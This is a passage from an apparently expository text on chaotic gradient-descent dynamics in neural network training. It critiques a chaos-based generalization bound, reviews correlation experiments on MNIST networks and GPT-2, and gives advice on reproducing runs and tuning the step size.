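where B is the largest possible loss and δ is the precision at which the proof distinguishes models. With 60,000 training images and δ = 0.01, this term is below B only if D is less than about 814. The smallest network that Tuci and colleagues tested has 12,960 parameters. Most of a network's curvatures are close to zero, and a flat direction has a rate near zero, so it adds almost a full unit to D. The bound may therefore be too large to guarantee anything for real networks.

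It also depends on strong assumptions:

- The loss must be bounded and cannot change too steeply with the parameters.
- A unique bounded attractor must exist, with similar long-run stretching throughout.
- The update may not flatten any direction completely at any point of the attractor.

The last condition excludes the chaos on the double well, because the map there folds at a point where its slope is zero. Another term in the bound measures how much information the attractor contains about the training data. In full-batch training, the data determine the attractor exactly, so this term can be infinite. Tuci and colleagues give another bound that omits this term but requires a form of stability.

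Tuci and colleagues treat a positive g₁ as a sign of chaos, but regular oscillation can also make g₁ positive. On the double well at η = 1.1, the period-two orbit is stable, yet g₁ is about 0.70 because small gaps double at the orbit's sharper point. The bound also does not imply that chaos improves generalization. Stronger stretching tends to raise D, which weakens the guarantee, while a stable minimum has D = 0.

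The experiments test whether D ranks trained networks correctly, which is a weaker requirement than an accurate bound. In the smallest network, trained on MNIST with 25 combinations of step size and batch size, D correlated with the generalization gap more strongly than the other measures did. The largest stretching rate alone had a weak negative correlation. In a network with 278,800 parameters, D did best when all combinations were compared, but the measures performed about equally when only the step size or only the batch size varied. D's advantage may therefore come partly from the confounding that Tan and colleagues described, especially since η appears in the formula for D.

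In GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, smoothed estimates of D had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap across three optimizers. Ordinary sharpness was unreliable, and its correlation with the gap was strongly negative under AdamW, a variant of Adam. These results are evidence that the full range of curvatures is more informative about the gap than the largest curvature alone, but they do not show that chaos caused any network to generalize better.

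### Where small-step theory misleads

Gradient flow poorly approximates gradient descent when the outcome depends on overshooting. It predicts that the imbalance between two layers never changes, and it can neither leave nor jump over a local minimum. Adding the usual correction, (η/4)‖∇L‖², to the loss cannot remove a local minimum, because the correction is zero, its lowest possible value, wherever the gradient vanishes.

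Guarantees that the loss falls at every step are correct, but they can also mislead, because steady progress may lead to a poor nearby minimum. These guarantees usually require η to be below the reciprocal of the greatest curvature anywhere. In the escape example, the dip has a curvature of about 10, so η would have to be below 0.1, which would keep gradient descent in the dip. Rejecting every step that raises the loss would usually prevent the escape too.

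### Repeating a run and tuning the step size

When training is sensitive, repeating it exactly requires the same starting weights, the same batches in the same order and the same rounding at every step. Even a change of hardware can alter the final weights. It is more realistic to expect repeated runs to have similar statistics, as the four VGG-16 runs did. A comparison between two training methods should therefore use several runs of each, since a tiny disturbance could cause a difference between two single runs.

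How closely a repeated run matches the original depends on η. In the ReLU network that Liang and Montúfar trained, the result of one run helped predict the results of neighboring runs only at smaller step sizes. A search for the single best η among larger values may therefore select a lucky run. Rerunning that η and nearby values from several starting points would reveal this. A slightly smaller η with consistent results is usually safer.

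Some automatic methods tune η by differentiating the final loss with respect to η through the whole training run. Chaos makes that derivative almost useless. On the double well at η = 2, the effect of a small change in η roughly triples with every step, so after a few dozen steps the derivative is accurate only over a tiny range of step sizes.

Sharpness is also an unreliable warning sign. In the small transformer that Farid trained, it stayed above 2/η without causing divergence. Trial runs with slightly different values of η are a more direct test, because they show whether a small change alters the result.
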